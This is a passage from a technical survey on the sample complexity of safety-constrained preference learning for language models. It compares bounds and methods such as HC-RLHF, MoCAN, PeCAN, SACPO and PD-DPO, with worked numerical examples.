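with probability at least 1 − δ, for a constant C. Suppose that the developer wants strict feasibility and a loss of at most ε, and allows half of the loss for each reward. The target part is below ε/2 if ε1² ≤ βε, and the constraint part is below ε/2 if ε2 ≤ ε/(4Λ). Solving for N gives

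N ≥ C² · (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²s) · max(1/(βε), 16Λ²/ε²).

The constraint's entry in the maximum is nearly always the larger one. With β = 0.1, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first entry is 1,000 and the second is 160,000. If the bounds reflect how many judgments are needed in practice, a developer who has every pair judged on both criteria is buying far more target judgments than necessary and would do better to spend most of the budget on the constraint. Under relaxed feasibility with a lowered threshold, the second entry becomes 4/ε², which is still much larger than the first for small ε.

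The effect of each quantity on the strict bound, when the constraint decides it, is as follows:

| Change | Effect on N |
|---|---|
| Halve the permitted loss ε | 4 times as many |
| Halve the slack ρ, if Λ doubles as a result | 4 times as many |
| Halve the coverage s | 2 times as many |
| Double the number of features d, with the best possible coverage | about 4 times as many |
| Raise the limit B on the reward parameters from 1 to 2 | 35 times as many |

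The effect of d is larger than it appears in the formula. With feature vectors of length at most 1, s is at most 2/d, so the ratio d/s is at least d²/2. Latham and Moharrami note that treating s as a constant hides this dependence. They also give a sharper error bound for each policy, which depends only on how well the data cover that policy's average features. In the example, this bound is 0.015 for the plain policy, equal to the violation in the first row, while the general bound is 0.025.

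An appendix to the paper replaces the unspecified C with explicit numbers, so we can check how loose the theorem's bound is. In the example, a comparison of the two responses favours the safer one with probability 62.2% if D is 0.50 and 61.1% if D is 0.45. This difference of 1.2 percentage points equals one standard error after about 1,700 comparisons. Estimating D to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 6,500 comparisons. A uniform reference policy produces the same response twice in half of all pairs, and these pairs provide no information about D, so the developer needs about 13,000 pairs. The explicit formula, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, gives about a million pairs.

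Much of that excess comes from using the flattest part of the logistic curve for every comparison. The appendix derives an alternative bound in which N grows with the reward range roughly like B²e^(2B) instead of e^(4B), but with its explicit constants, this bound is smaller only when B exceeds about 3.3 and N is large.

Further constraints add little to N. With m constraints, the error bounds have to hold for m + 1 rewards at once, and allowing each a failure probability of δ/(m + 1) changes log(1/δ) to log((m + 1)/δ). Going from one constraint to ten adds 1.7 to this logarithm, which is about 0.2% of the total with 768 features. But N is the number of pairs, and people have to judge each pair on every criterion, so the number of human comparisons grows from 2N to 11N.

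The losses from the constraints also add up, as λ_2ε_2 + … + λ_(m+1)ε_(m+1). If one policy exceeds every threshold by at least ρ, the sum of the multipliers cannot exceed the limit for a single constraint with slack ρ. The logarithm therefore accounts for the full statistical burden per criterion only if adding constraints leaves the joint slack unchanged. The bisection method does not carry over either, because it searches for a single multiplier.

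### Whether the slower rate is necessary

So far, 1/ε² is only an upper bound. The argument below is only a sketch, but it suggests that 1/ε² is unavoidable, because two problems can require different policies yet produce nearly the same data.

Let D be 0.50 in problem A and 0.45 in problem B, with everything else as in the example. A learner that cannot tell the two problems apart has to use the same policy for both. If it must never violate the constraint, it has to give the safer response at least 83.3% of the time, which loses 0.038 in problem A. If it may violate the constraint slightly, the best compromise is to give the safer response about 80.9% of the time. This loses 0.011 in problem A and violates the constraint by 0.011 in problem B, and any other share makes one of these two errors larger.

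A learner that guarantees errors of at most 0.01 in both problems must therefore distinguish between them. Doing so with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other takes about 18,000 comparisons of the two responses.

Now let the two values of D differ by a smaller amount Δ. The unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to Δ, but n comparisons are enough to detect only differences larger than about 2/√n. The error is therefore at least of order 1/√n, and reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, even under relaxed feasibility. Under strict feasibility, the loss in problem A is about λ⋆ times the surplus of constraint reward, so the number of comparisons needed grows like λ⋆²/ε². Both rates match the upper bounds above in their dependence on ε, and the rate for strict feasibility also matches in its dependence on λ⋆.

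Uncertainty about the target reward does much less harm. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, considers two indistinguishable problems without constraints. One action is better than the other by g in the first problem and worse by g in the second. Whatever the learner does, its losses in the two problems add up to at least

2β · log cosh(g/(2β)).

For small g this is about g²/(4β). With β = 0.1 and g = 0.025, the reward difference changes by 0.05 between the problems, as it did for the constraint. The unavoidable loss is then about 0.0008 per problem, compared with 0.011 for the constraint. Halving g divides the smaller loss by four. The loss becomes proportional to g only when g is large compared with β.

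No lower bound appears to have been published for learning a constrained policy from a fixed set of comparisons. The unconstrained lower bounds apply, because the constraint may have a threshold that every good policy meets, but with a KL penalty they are only of order d/(βε). A full proof would have to extend the sketch to many features and uneven coverage. Kim and colleagues do this for unconstrained learning, using d responses, a set of nearly uniform candidates for the optimal policy, and a reference policy chosen to make the informative responses rare.

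Lower bounds exist for related problems in which the learner chooses what to observe. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022) studies how to find the best single option under an unknown linear constraint. In its analysis, the worst case requires on the order of d/c² observations, where c is the smallest distance from the constraint boundary among the options with at least as high a reward as the correct one. This bound has the same inverse-square form as the sketch, but it applies to a learner that must identify exactly the right option, whereas a policy that mixes responses can be slightly wrong.

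*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves that over T rounds of online learning, the total loss is at least of order

max(d√T, (1 − r0)/g0²),

where r0 is the reward of a known safe action and g0 is the margin by which that action meets the constraint. The first term is the usual loss without a constraint. The second is due to the constraint, and if g0 is as small as 1/√T, the learner can lose a constant amount in every round. This separates constrained from unconstrained learning rigorously, but for a learner that observes rewards and costs and must respect the constraint in each round. Whether the square on g0 is the right power remains open.

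### Simulations

Latham and Moharrami test their method on synthetic problems with 100 prompts and ten responses each, where they know the true rewards. As the dataset grows from zero to 3,000 pairs, the violation and the loss, averaged over five random seeds, both fall to nearly zero. Reference policies that favour the target reward start with larger violations. These runs change the threshold along with the reference policy, so they do not isolate the effect of coverage.

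Their other experiment uses PKU-SafeRLHF, with safety as the target and helpfulness as the constraint. Sentence-BERT, a pre-trained text encoder, produces the 768 features of each prompt and response. Each prompt has only the two recorded responses as candidates, and the reference policy chooses between them according to the length-adjusted probability that the Alpaca-7B model assigns to each.

| Average fitted score | Reference policy, training data | Learned policy, training data | Learned policy, test data |
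|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness (constraint, at least −0.647) | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |

The learned policy improves on both criteria and meets the threshold on the test prompts. But the scores come from the same fitted rewards that the algorithm optimised, so they show that the multiplier was set correctly, not that people would find the responses helpful enough. The table could look the same even if r̂2 were systematically wrong. The policy also only picks between two recorded responses, so the test avoids the hardest part of the real problem, which is that a language model can write responses unlike any in the data.

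The experiment does not test the theorem's sample counts, because it uses only one dataset size and the pairs did not come from the constructed reference policy. The theorem would also give no useful guarantee here. The longer of the two fitted parameter vectors has length 116, and with B = 116 the factor 1/γ is about 10^100, so the error bound is no better than the trivial limit 2B. A bound based on the actual spread of the rewards would be much smaller.

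### Testing the finished policy

A developer can also train the policy by any method and test it afterwards on data that played no part in the training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into their method, HC-RLHF. They set aside part of the prompts, train on the rest, and let the finished policy respond to m of the held-out prompts. A cost model, fitted beforehand to comparisons on harmfulness, scores each response. The policy passes if

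average cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m

is no higher than the permitted average cost. Here t is the value that a Student's t variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe, and the developer may go back to the original model.

The algorithm returns an unsafe policy only if the true average cost is above the limit while the upper confidence bound is below it. The bound is then below the true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ. The t-test requires the sample average to be normally distributed, which is approximately true for large m. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, but it requires costs in a known range and gives a wider margin. With δ = 0.1, m = 4,000, a standard deviation of 1 and a range of 10, the margin is 0.02 with the t-test and 0.17 with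 Hoeffding's inequality.

The number of features does not appear in either margin, because the test evaluates a single policy with a fixed cost model. Checking a policy therefore takes far fewer samples than learning one, and each sample requires one output from the policy and one reward-model call instead of a human judgment. A developer who tests k policies on the same held-out prompts can keep the guarantee by running each test at δ/k, which again adds only a logarithm.

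Chittepu and colleagues train the policy to pass the test. They also add a safety margin to the average cost during training, and they inflate this margin because training evaluates policies on the same data repeatedly. This makes a pass more likely, but an algorithm that always answered "No Solution Found" would still satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee how often the algorithm returns a policy or how good that policy is.

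The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not the true costs. In the two-response example, suppose that the fitted difference is 0.50 and the true one is 0.45. A policy that gives the safer response 81% of the time improves the fitted score by 0.155 and passes the test if m is large enough. Its true improvement is 0.139, and sampling more responses would not reveal the error. The conservative threshold of Latham and Moharrami allows for errors in the fitted reward but treats averages as exact. The two methods can be combined by lowering the permitted cost in the test by ε2, which covers both kinds of error, and the failure probabilities add.

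Another weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model only to comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. Their cost limit of 0 therefore may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

The main experiment on the guarantee consisted of 30 runs of the method with δ = 0.1, each on a resampled training set of 1,000 examples, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All 30 policies passed the safety test, and none proved unsafe on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in 30 runs would be about 4%, so the result weakly supports the guarantee. Because no policy failed the safety test, the experiment does not show that the test catches unsafe policies.

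A second experiment compares HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12, with 4,000 held-out examples for the safety test. In a single run at each limit, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. The cost model was again used to determine whether each limit was met. GPT-4o mini, which was not part of the training process, also compared responses to 100 unseen prompts from three-billion-parameter models trained with each method. It rated the HC-RLHF response more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

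## How many reward-model calls it takes to set the multiplier

A developer with a trained reward model for r1 and a trained safety model for r2 can score hundreds of thousands of responses without collecting more human judgments. Only the optimal multiplier, λ⋆, remains unknown. Testing a value of λ normally means training a language model with it. Huang, Li and colleagues instead use scored responses from the reference policy to estimate λ⋆ before any training.

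### The dual function

For each λ, the dual function D(λ) is the largest value that the Lagrangian takes over all policies. The policy π_λ attains this value, which is β · E[log Z_λ(x)] − λb, and Z_λ(x) is the reference policy's average of exp((r1 + λr2)/β). Write h = r2 − b for the constraint reward less its required level. Moving λb inside the exponential then gives

D(λ) = β · E_x[ log E_ref[ exp((r1 + λh)/β) ] ],

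where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses to one prompt and E_x averages over prompts. If the requirement is a margin m over the reference policy, h is r2 minus the reference policy's average score minus m.

The slope of D at λ is E_π_λ[h], the amount by which π_λ beats the threshold. The second derivative is Var(h)/β, where the variance is over the responses of π_λ to one prompt, averaged over prompts. A variance is never negative, so D is convex, and its lowest point over λ ≥ 0 is λ⋆. In the two-response example, with β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0, the values are as follows:

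| λ | Share of answers under π_λ | D(λ) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.72 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 1.20 | 40% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The minimum, 0.39, is the value of the constrained optimum.

The curvature of D is 0.48 at the minimum but below 0.001 at λ = 5, where the policy refuses almost every time and h hardly varies. D is therefore strongly convex, with curvature above some positive constant, only near λ⋆. Huang, Li and colleagues prove this local property assuming that safety scores differ between responses to the same prompt. If the scores depended on the prompt alone, no policy could change the average score and D would be a straight line.

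Gradient descent finds the minimum by repeating

λ ← max(0, λ − α · D′(λ)).

With a step size α of 1 and a start at λ = 0, ten steps bring λ to within 0.002 of λ⋆ in the example. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the remaining error by about 0.52. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε) for an error of ε in λ. (They put the largest possible curvature at G/β, where G is the largest absolute safety score. A variance can be as large as G², so the limit should be G²/β, which changes the constant in the step count but not the logarithm.)

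### Fitting the multiplier, then training once

Huang, Li and colleagues build a two-stage method, MoCAN, on this formula. In the first stage, the reference policy generates I responses to each of K prompts, and the two models score them. The algorithm stores the scores, replaces the averages in D with averages over the stored responses, and minimises the result. In the paper's illustration, K is 1,000 and I is 128, so this stage takes 128,000 responses and 256,000 reward-model calls. The same scores work for any threshold and any β, so a developer can compare many settings without generating new responses.

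The second stage is ordinary training with the combined reward r1 + λr2. MoCAN takes pairs of responses, draws an artificial preference for each pair from the Bradley-Terry model with the combined reward, and trains the language model on these preferences with DPO. Scoring both responses in each of the dataset's roughly 27,000 training pairs with both reward models takes about 108,000 more calls.

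Training one 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on a single GPU. Methods that adjust λ during training have to generate new responses from the current model at every update, which MoCAN avoids.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more responses

The logarithmic step count concerns the minimisation only. With stored scores, gradient descent minimises

D̂(λ) = (β/K) · Σ_k log[ (1/I) · Σ_i exp((r1 + λh)/β) ],

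where k runs over prompts and i over the responses to each. A million steps find the same minimum as a few dozen. Its distance from λ⋆ depends on K and I, which do not appear in the convergence theorem.

Using only K prompts causes a random error that shrinks like 1/√K. Using a limited number of responses per prompt also causes a bias, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true mean. For example, if the sample average is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the true mean is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is 0.55. Using more prompts does not reduce this bias.

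The bias matters for the multiplier because it also affects the slope. The estimated slope is a weighted average of h over the stored responses, with weights proportional to exp((r1 + λh)/β). With one response per prompt, that response has a weight of 1 whatever λ is, so every policy π_λ appears to be exactly as safe as the reference policy. For large I, the error is about

estimated slope − true slope ≈ −Cov(π_λ/π_ref, h)/I,

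with the covariance taken over the responses of π_λ and averaged over prompts. If π_λ favours safer responses than the reference policy does, the covariance is positive and the policy looks less safe than it is.

In the two-response example, the reference policy answers half the time and the constraint allows answering 40% of the time. With two responses per prompt and an unlimited number of such prompts, the fitted multiplier is 1.42 instead of 1.20. The resulting policy answers only 30% of the time, so it is safer than necessary and less helpful. But if the constraint allowed 60%, more than the reference policy's share, the fitted multiplier would be 0.58 instead of 0.80, and the policy would violate the constraint by answering 70% of the time.

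Huang, Li and colleagues observe the first kind of error when they vary the size of the stored dataset. With 128 responses per prompt, the multiplier stabilizes by about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. With 1,000 prompts but fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the multiplier is too large, especially for strict margins. They advise developers to worry more about the number of responses per prompt than the number of prompts.

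### Rare responses with large weights

How many responses are enough depends on how far π_λ is from the reference policy. Take a prompt for which one response has a reference probability of 0.01 and a combined reward 5β higher than all the others. Its weight is e^5, or 148 times theirs, so its share under π_λ is

0.01 · 148/(0.01 · 148 + 0.99) = 60%.

The chance that 128 draws miss this response entirely is 0.99^128, or 28%. When they miss it, the stored scores contain no sign that it exists. When they include it once, its estimated share is 54%, and when they include it three times, 78%. The table gives the average over many such prompts:

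| Responses per prompt | Chance of missing the response | Average estimated share (true share 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 23% |
| 128 | 28% | 46% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 57% |
| 2,048 | almost 0 | 59% |

If the rare response is a tactful refusal that scores one point higher on safety than the alternatives, 128 draws understate the policy's average safety by 0.14.

The coverage coefficient C(π), the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, summarises the difficulty. It equals 1 for the reference policy and about 36 for π_λ in this example. Under the usual approximation for weighted samples, I draws from the reference policy are about as informative as I/C draws from π_λ, so the 128 draws are equivalent to about 3.5. The bias in D̂ is roughly −β(C − 1)/(2I), so its magnitude also grows with C.

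Under these approximations, estimating the average constraint reward to within α requires K of order 1/α² to control the random error and I of order C/α to control the bias. The total number of responses is therefore of order C/α³, so halving α takes roughly eight times as many. This calculation assumes large I and the plain estimator, and a method that corrected for the bias could need fewer responses.

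A developer can check whether there are too few stored responses to each prompt by fitting λ again with half of them. If λ changes, there are too few, but there may still be too few even if it doesn't change, because a response with a reference probability of one in a million will almost certainly be missing from both 64 draws and 128.

Testing the trained model's own responses, as Chittepu and colleagues do, avoids the exponential weights. But if the policy misses the threshold, the developer has to adjust λ and train again. MoCAN needs fewer training runs but more reward-model calls on the reference policy's responses, and this trade-off gets worse as the target policy moves away from the reference policy.

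### Predicted and measured safety

Huang, Li and colleagues used the stored scores to predict the improvement in average safety score over the reference policy for eight multipliers between 0.10 and 2.0. They then trained the Alpaca-7B model with each multiplier and scored its responses to test prompts. The predicted improvements range from −1.42 to 5.39 points. For six multipliers, the prediction falls within the 95% confidence interval for the measured improvement, and for the other two, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted.

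This is good evidence that stored scores can guide the choice of λ, but weaker evidence that the trained models are close to the constrained optimum. The experiments use β = 0.1, so a one-point lead in combined reward multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000. One of the 128 responses will therefore often get nearly all the weight, and the prediction will be close to that response's safety score. The true π_λ might put most of its probability on responses that are too rare to appear in the sample. If DPO training also fails to find them, the prediction and the measurement would agree with each other but both differ from the optimum.

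The safety model supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so their agreement doesn't show whether people would find the responses safe. GPT-4-turbo compared the trained models' responses with those of the original model as a separate check. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the best safety of the methods tested, including the Safe RLHF model. PeCAN, the paper's preference-based method, did slightly worse.

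### How sampling grows with coverage

Theorems on sampling from a base model show that coverage also limits other algorithms. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts reward queries separately from samples drawn from the model. Its learner has no constraint and collects rewards as it learns. The learner's policies are proportional to π_ref · exp(θ·φ/β), where φ is a vector of d features. Let M be the largest value of π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π⋆ is the optimal policy. In the rare-response example, M is 60.

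For rewards that differ by at most 1 and d of at least 1/β³, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of

min(M, e^(1/(2β)))

samples in the worst case, unless it asks for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses. The hard case has a single good response that the base model rarely gives. An algorithm may also sample from any other policy in the class, but such a policy produces the good response often only if θ already points in nearly the right direction, and guessing that direction takes exponentially many tries in d. The remaining option is to sample from the base model until the response turns up. Known methods need only a polynomial number of reward queries whatever the coverage is, so the obstacle is the amount of sampling and not the amount of feedback.

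The bound is for finding a good policy and does not directly apply to estimating one multiplier. But a response that never appears among the stored scores cannot influence λ, and part of the algorithm of Foster and colleagues estimates the same quantity that MoCAN needs. To sample from a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(f/β) for a fitted reward f, their procedure first estimates the normalising constant for the prompt, as MoCAN does inside the logarithm. It uses

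N = 4M · log(4/δ)

draws for this, where M is a limit on the ratio between the two policies and δ is the permitted failure probability. With M = 60 and δ = 0.01, N is about 1,440 per prompt, eleven times the 128 in MoCAN's illustration. This number is chosen to be sufficient, and fewer draws may do.

M can be very large for long responses. If the optimal policy makes each of 20 successive tokens twice as likely as the base model does, the ratio for the whole sequence is about a million. Foster and colleagues show that exploring token by token can replace this ratio with the ratio for a single token, which is 2 in this example. Their result requires that the optimal policy can be represented token by token in the same linear form, which is a stronger assumption than the ones above.

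The number of reward-model calls also depends on the penalty. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how to pick a good response to one prompt from a base model's samples, using a given reward model and no constraint. Rejection sampling draws responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its weight. Sampling from the KL-regularised optimum this way can take on the order of e^(R/β) draws for rewards between 0 and R. With R = 1, that is 22,000 draws at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. With a χ² penalty, the weights grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and about R/β draws suffice, up to logarithms. Huang, Li and colleagues show that their two-stage approach extends to other penalties of this kind, so a developer could also set a multiplier under the χ² penalty. The resulting policy would solve a different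 problem, with its own β.

### Errors that more calls cannot remove

The analysis so far has treated the scores as the true rewards. If the safety model overrates a response, scoring it again gives the same wrong number, and drawing more samples only makes the algorithm's estimate of the wrong multiplier more precise.

Huang, Li and colleagues bound the consequences in a stability theorem. They measure a model's error on pairs of responses from the reference policy. For the safety model, ε2² is the average squared error in the score difference between the two responses, and ε1² is the same for the reward model. Errors that depend only on the prompt cancel. If π̂ is the policy that results from the fitted models, then, for a constraint stated as a margin over the reference policy,

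violation ≤ (1 + √C(π̂)) · ε2/√2,

loss of value ≤ (√C(π̂) + √C(π⋆)) · ε1/√2.

The short version of the theorem gives these as being of order ε2 and ε1, which hides the coverage factors.

The rare response shows why the bound needs these factors. If the safety model overrates that response by one point and is right about all the others, ε2 is only 0.14, because the response is so rare under the reference policy. But the trained policy gives that response 60% of the time, so the policy's true improvement in safety is 0.59 points smaller than the model's scores indicate. The bound on this gap is 0.70, which is fairly tight here.

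The theorem requires the true optimum π⋆ to satisfy the constraint under the fitted models, which is why the loss of value contains no term with λε2. A developer can meet this requirement by lowering the threshold by the possible error, as in learning from fixed comparisons, but this increases the permitted violation. The theorem also assumes that D is minimized exactly, so the errors from using 128 responses per prompt add to the errors it covers.

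Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no algorithm can escape the dependence on coverage. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of a reward model on the base model's responses, and let C be at least 16. However many responses an algorithm draws and scores, there is a problem on which it loses at least

(1/4) · √C · ε

compared with some policy whose coverage coefficient is at most C. Like the other unconstrained lower bounds, this one also applies to constrained alignment. Once λ is fixed, the reward in question is r1 + λr2, so ε can be as large as the reward model's error plus λ times the safety model's.

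Extra calls can even do harm. The most common way to use them is Best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang, Block and colleagues bound its loss, up to constants and logarithms, by

C/N + √N · ε.

A larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, so the first term falls with N, but it is also more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model scores far too high, so the second term rises. With C = 36 and ε = 0.01, the terms are equal at about N = 235, where each is 0.15. At N = 10,000 the second term is 1, which is the whole range of the reward. A lower bound confirms that the loss does grow like √N · ε on some problems.

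One proposed method uses the χ² penalty, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. With about √C/ε draws, or 600 in this example, it reaches a loss of order √C · ε, which matches the lower bound up to constants. Any method needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws. A reward model ten times as accurate would lower the attainable loss tenfold, but the developer would need about ten times as many draws to benefit fully.

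In experiments on school mathematics problems, Best-of-N with 8,192 responses and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%. The χ² method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method raised it by 12.4%. Replacing the reward model therefore made far more difference than changing how the algorithm used its scores.

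## Reward models compared with direct training on preferences

A reward model is a large network that a developer has to train, store and run. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids this by fitting the language model directly to human comparisons. This saves memory but does not necessarily reduce the number of comparisons needed. For constrained alignment, Du and colleagues prove that direct training and fitted reward models lead to the same policies from the same comparisons, provided that every allowed reward function has a matching policy and vice versa. The two methods can need different numbers of comparisons only when the allowed reward functions and policies do not match in this way.

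### Why ordinary DPO does not extend at once

With one reward r and no constraint, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels when people compare two responses. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes a statement about the policy alone:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x))).

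DPO picks the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the two-response example, where β is 0.5 and the reference policy answers half the time, 73% of people find the answer more helpful than the refusal. DPO therefore trains a policy that answers 88% of the time, the same rate as a policy trained on a fitted reward.

The constrained optimum has the same form, with r1 + λr2 in place of r. DPO would need comparisons judged on this combined reward to learn it directly. At the right multiplier, 1.20, about 45% of people would prefer the answer on the combined reward. But the annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the dataset contains no such comparisons.

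Pooling the two datasets, with λ times as much weight on harmlessness, is not equivalent to training on the combined reward. Pooling averages choice probabilities, whereas the combined reward adds rewards, and the logistic function that converts rewards to probabilities is nonlinear. The error is small when the reward gaps are small. In the example, pooling gives a policy that answers 41% of the time instead of 40%, after a correction for the total weight. But suppose the answer scores 4 higher than the other response on helpfulness and 1 lower on harmlessness, and λ is 4. The two responses then have equal combined rewards, and the best policy answers half the time. In the pooled data the answer wins 41% of the weighted judgments, and the policy trained on them answers only 3% of the time.

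MoCAN fits reward models and uses them to generate artificial comparisons on the combined reward. Three other methods use the human comparisons without separate reward models.

### Training in two steps

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* proposes a method called SACPO, which trains the model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. Let π_1 be the policy that is best for r1 alone. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials,

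π_λ(y|x) = π_1(y|x) · exp(λ r2(x,y)/β) / Y(x),

where Y(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula for ordinary alignment with reward r2, except that π_1 has taken the place of the reference policy and β/λ the place of β. The second step can therefore be ordinary DPO on the harmlessness comparisons.

In the two-response example, π_1 answers 88% of the time, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. The refusal's safety reward is higher by 1, so with λ at 1.20 the second step multiplies these odds by exp(−1.20/0.5), or 0.09. The new odds are 2 to 3, so the policy answers 40% of the time, which is the correct rate.

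In theory, the order of the steps makes no difference. The two datasets can have different sizes and different prompts, so a developer could collect more judgments on one criterion than on the other. Either step can use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from yes-or-no judgments of single responses instead of comparisons. But the factorisation holds only for the KL penalty in its usual direction. With the χ² penalty, which reduces the need for coverage in unconstrained learning, the second step would no longer lead to the constrained optimum.

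SACPO's main weakness is that the developer has to choose the multiplier λ. This choice produces the multiplier gap in its error bounds that Du and colleagues object to. In the example, a multiplier that is too small by 0.1 misses the threshold by about 0.05, and one that is too small by 0.2 misses it by 0.10. Collecting more comparisons does not shrink this error, because SACPO has no step that learns λ from them. Bounded rewards limit the size of the violation, but it can still be large enough to make the constraint meaningless.

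*Stepwise Alignment* gives a tighter upper limit on λ⋆ than Latham and Moharrami do, because it uses the value of the constrained optimum instead of the unconstrained one. In the example, the limit falls from 2.66 to 1.84. But the developer does not know the constrained value before solving the problem, and any multiplier between 0 and 1.84 would still be within the limit. A developer can instead repeat the second step for several values of λ and test each finished policy. Testing against an absolute threshold requires safety labels or a safety model, which brings back some of the work that direct training was supposed to avoid.

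### Using log-probabilities as rewards

PeCAN, the preference-based method of Huang and colleagues, computes the multiplier from the comparisons. It first trains two separate policies with DPO, π_1 on helpfulness and π_2 on harmlessness. If this training succeeds, then up to terms that depend only on the prompt,

r1 = β log(π_1/π_ref) and r2 = β log(π_2/π_ref).

PeCAN then works like MoCAN, but uses these log-ratios in place of the reward and safety models' scores. It computes λ⋆ and trains a third policy on the combined score. The requirement must be a margin over the reference policy, because the log-ratios do not determine a zero point either. A developer can also reuse existing aligned models if their KL strengths are known, even when those strengths differ.

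PeCAN uses language models as reward models instead of fitting a separate one, and they may be poor reward models. Huang and colleagues attribute PeCAN's slightly worse results to imperfect training of π_1 and π_2, which leaves the log-ratios inaccurate. Errors can add up over a long response. If π_2 overestimates the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.025, the total error is 5, which at β = 0.1 is a reward error of 0.5.

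The stability theorem for this approach assumes that the true optimum π⋆ satisfies the constraint under the fitted rewards. When the constraint binds, π⋆ meets the true requirement exactly, so any negative estimation error in its score makes it violate the fitted constraint. If errors in both directions are equally likely, this happens in about half of all datasets. More comparisons shrink the error but do not make it less likely to be negative, so more data cannot guarantee that the assumption holds.

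In the example with the safer and the riskier response, the premise fails if the fitted difference is 0.45 and the true difference is 0.50. The learned policy then loses 0.038 in value, even if the target reward is exactly right. The theorem's bound on the loss depends only on the error in the target reward, so it would incorrectly give a loss of zero.

### Rearranging the objective

Du and colleagues call their method primal-dual DPO, or PD-DPO. They start from the formula for the combined reward and solve it for r2:

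r2 = (1/λ) · (β log(π/π_ref) − r1) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

They then put β log(π_1/π_ref) in place of r1, where π_1 is again a policy trained with DPO on helpfulness. This turns the harmlessness comparisons into statements about the combined policy π. After π_ref cancels, the probability that people judge y safer than y′ is

σ((β/λ) · [log(π(y|x)/π_1(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_1(y′|x))]).

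PD-DPO trains π to make the recorded harmlessness judgments most probable under this formula. For a fixed λ, its objective is the same function that SACPO minimises when SACPO's second step uses DPO, although this is hard to see because Du and colleagues write the objective with π_ref in every term. The new element in PD-DPO is a rule for learning λ.

In each round, the algorithm trains the policy π with the current multiplier λ, draws responses from π, and collects new safety labels to estimate their average cost. It raises λ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. The multiplier stays between 0 and 2Λ, where Λ is an upper bound on λ⋆ that the developer has to know. After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of the K policies at random.

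This procedure needs human judgments of two kinds, and the comparisons are the smaller part of what the theorem requires. The optimisation error shrinks like 1/√K, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Each round's cost estimate has to be accurate to about ε/Λ, which takes on the order of Λ⁴/ε⁴ labels. The total is of order

Λ⁴/ε⁶

safety labels. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is a hundred rounds of training and a million labels. These are sufficient numbers from one analysis, and a better way to set λ might need far fewer.

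### The same policies from the same comparisons

In their equivalence theorem, Du and colleagues show that PD-DPO has the same set of solutions as a two-stage procedure for a single round with fixed λ and π_1. The two-stage procedure fits a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons by maximum likelihood, then finds the best policy for the fitted combined reward.

The proof uses a correspondence between rewards and policies. Each candidate constraint reward r2 gives one policy, proportional to π_1 · exp(λr2/β). Conversely, the policy determines r2 up to a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. A reward and its policy assign the same probability to every recorded judgment. If some policy fitted the judgments better than the one from the best-fitting reward, that policy's reward would also fit better, which is a contradiction.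 The same argument works in the other direction.

For a given dataset, the two procedures return the same policy, so they make the same estimation errors. PD-DPO therefore needs neither more nor fewer comparisons in this setting. Retraining with a new λ extracts no further information from the comparisons, because it changes only the weight on the fitted r2 behind the policy.

By the theorem, a sharper analysis of fitted rewards, such as Latham and Moharrami's, also applies to direct training. If the policy class matches their linear rewards and the multiplier just meets the fitted threshold, DPO-style training returns the policy they analysed, so their bound applies to it.

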